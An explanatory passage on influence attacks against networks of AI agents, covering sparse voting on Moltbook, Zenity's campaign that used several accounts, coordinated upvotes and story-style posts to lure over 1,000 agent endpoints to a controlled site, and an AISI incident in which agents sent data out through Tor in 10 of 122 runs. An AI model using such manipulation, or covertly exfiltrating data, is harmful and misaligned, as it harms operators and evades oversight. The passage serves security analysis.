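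One reason may be that few agents voted. *Form Without Function* (2026) found that 53.9% of posts and 97.3% of comments had no upvotes. If the site ranked posts by upvotes alone, a single false vote would lift a post above more than half of the others. Honest agents also rarely downvoted posts. There were 19,340 downvotes on posts and about 3.16 million upvotes, a ratio of 0.6%, whereas downvotes typically make up 10% to 20% of votes on Reddit. *MoltGraph* (Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu, 2026) describes coordinated agents that exploit this kind of system by commenting on and upvoting posts to make them more visible.

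Researchers at the security company Zenity tested how far such manipulation could go. They published posts with links to a site they controlled, and Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* reports that the campaign reached more than 1,000 agent endpoints, the network locations from which agents connect, in under a week. The Decoder's *Moltbook, the 'thriving' social network for AI agents* adds that the researchers used several accounts, varied their posts and coordinated upvotes to make them visible. Other agents then began to spread versions of the posts on their own, which could make one campaign look like several independent sources. (A page from Zenity gives slightly lower figures for what appears to be the same campaign, with over 900 endpoints.)

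The campaign relied on how its posts were written as well as on quantity. In Zenity's laboratory tests, models largely ignored crude hidden instructions, but posts written as stories worked well. The campaign included no comparison without the extra accounts and upvotes, so their contribution is unknown.

The Zenity campaign resembles a flooding attack because outsiders used several accounts and coordinated votes to influence many agents. But each agent decided for itself whether to open the link, and the only collective result under attack was the order of posts. None of these incidents is a confirmed case of an outsider changing a group decision by flooding the agents making it.

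### Why the frequency of attacks is unknown

The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that such attacks are rare. Moltbook is public, so researchers can count its posts and votes, but a company that uses agents to approve software packages would probably keep the agents' discussions private. If the agents approved a malicious package, the company might blame poor reasoning. To recognise a flood, it would need the agents' answers from before and after the misleading messages arrived, and a way to find out who controlled the accounts that sent them.

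Discovery also depends on luck and on the attacker's mistakes. AISI's security team noticed its incident because an agent sent data through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic, and not because of the false reviewer. An agent that used the same deception over an ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed for longer.

Even a well-documented incident rarely provides a success rate. AISI's 10 runs out of 122 come from difficult tasks, permissive settings and a particular set of models, so they cannot be used to predict how often agents in ordinary use will behave this way. For the Zenity campaign, it is known how many agents opened the link, but not how many read the post and ignored it. The 1,000 visits would mean a success rate of about 0.5% if all of the roughly 185,000 active agents had read the post, but 50% if only 2,000 had.
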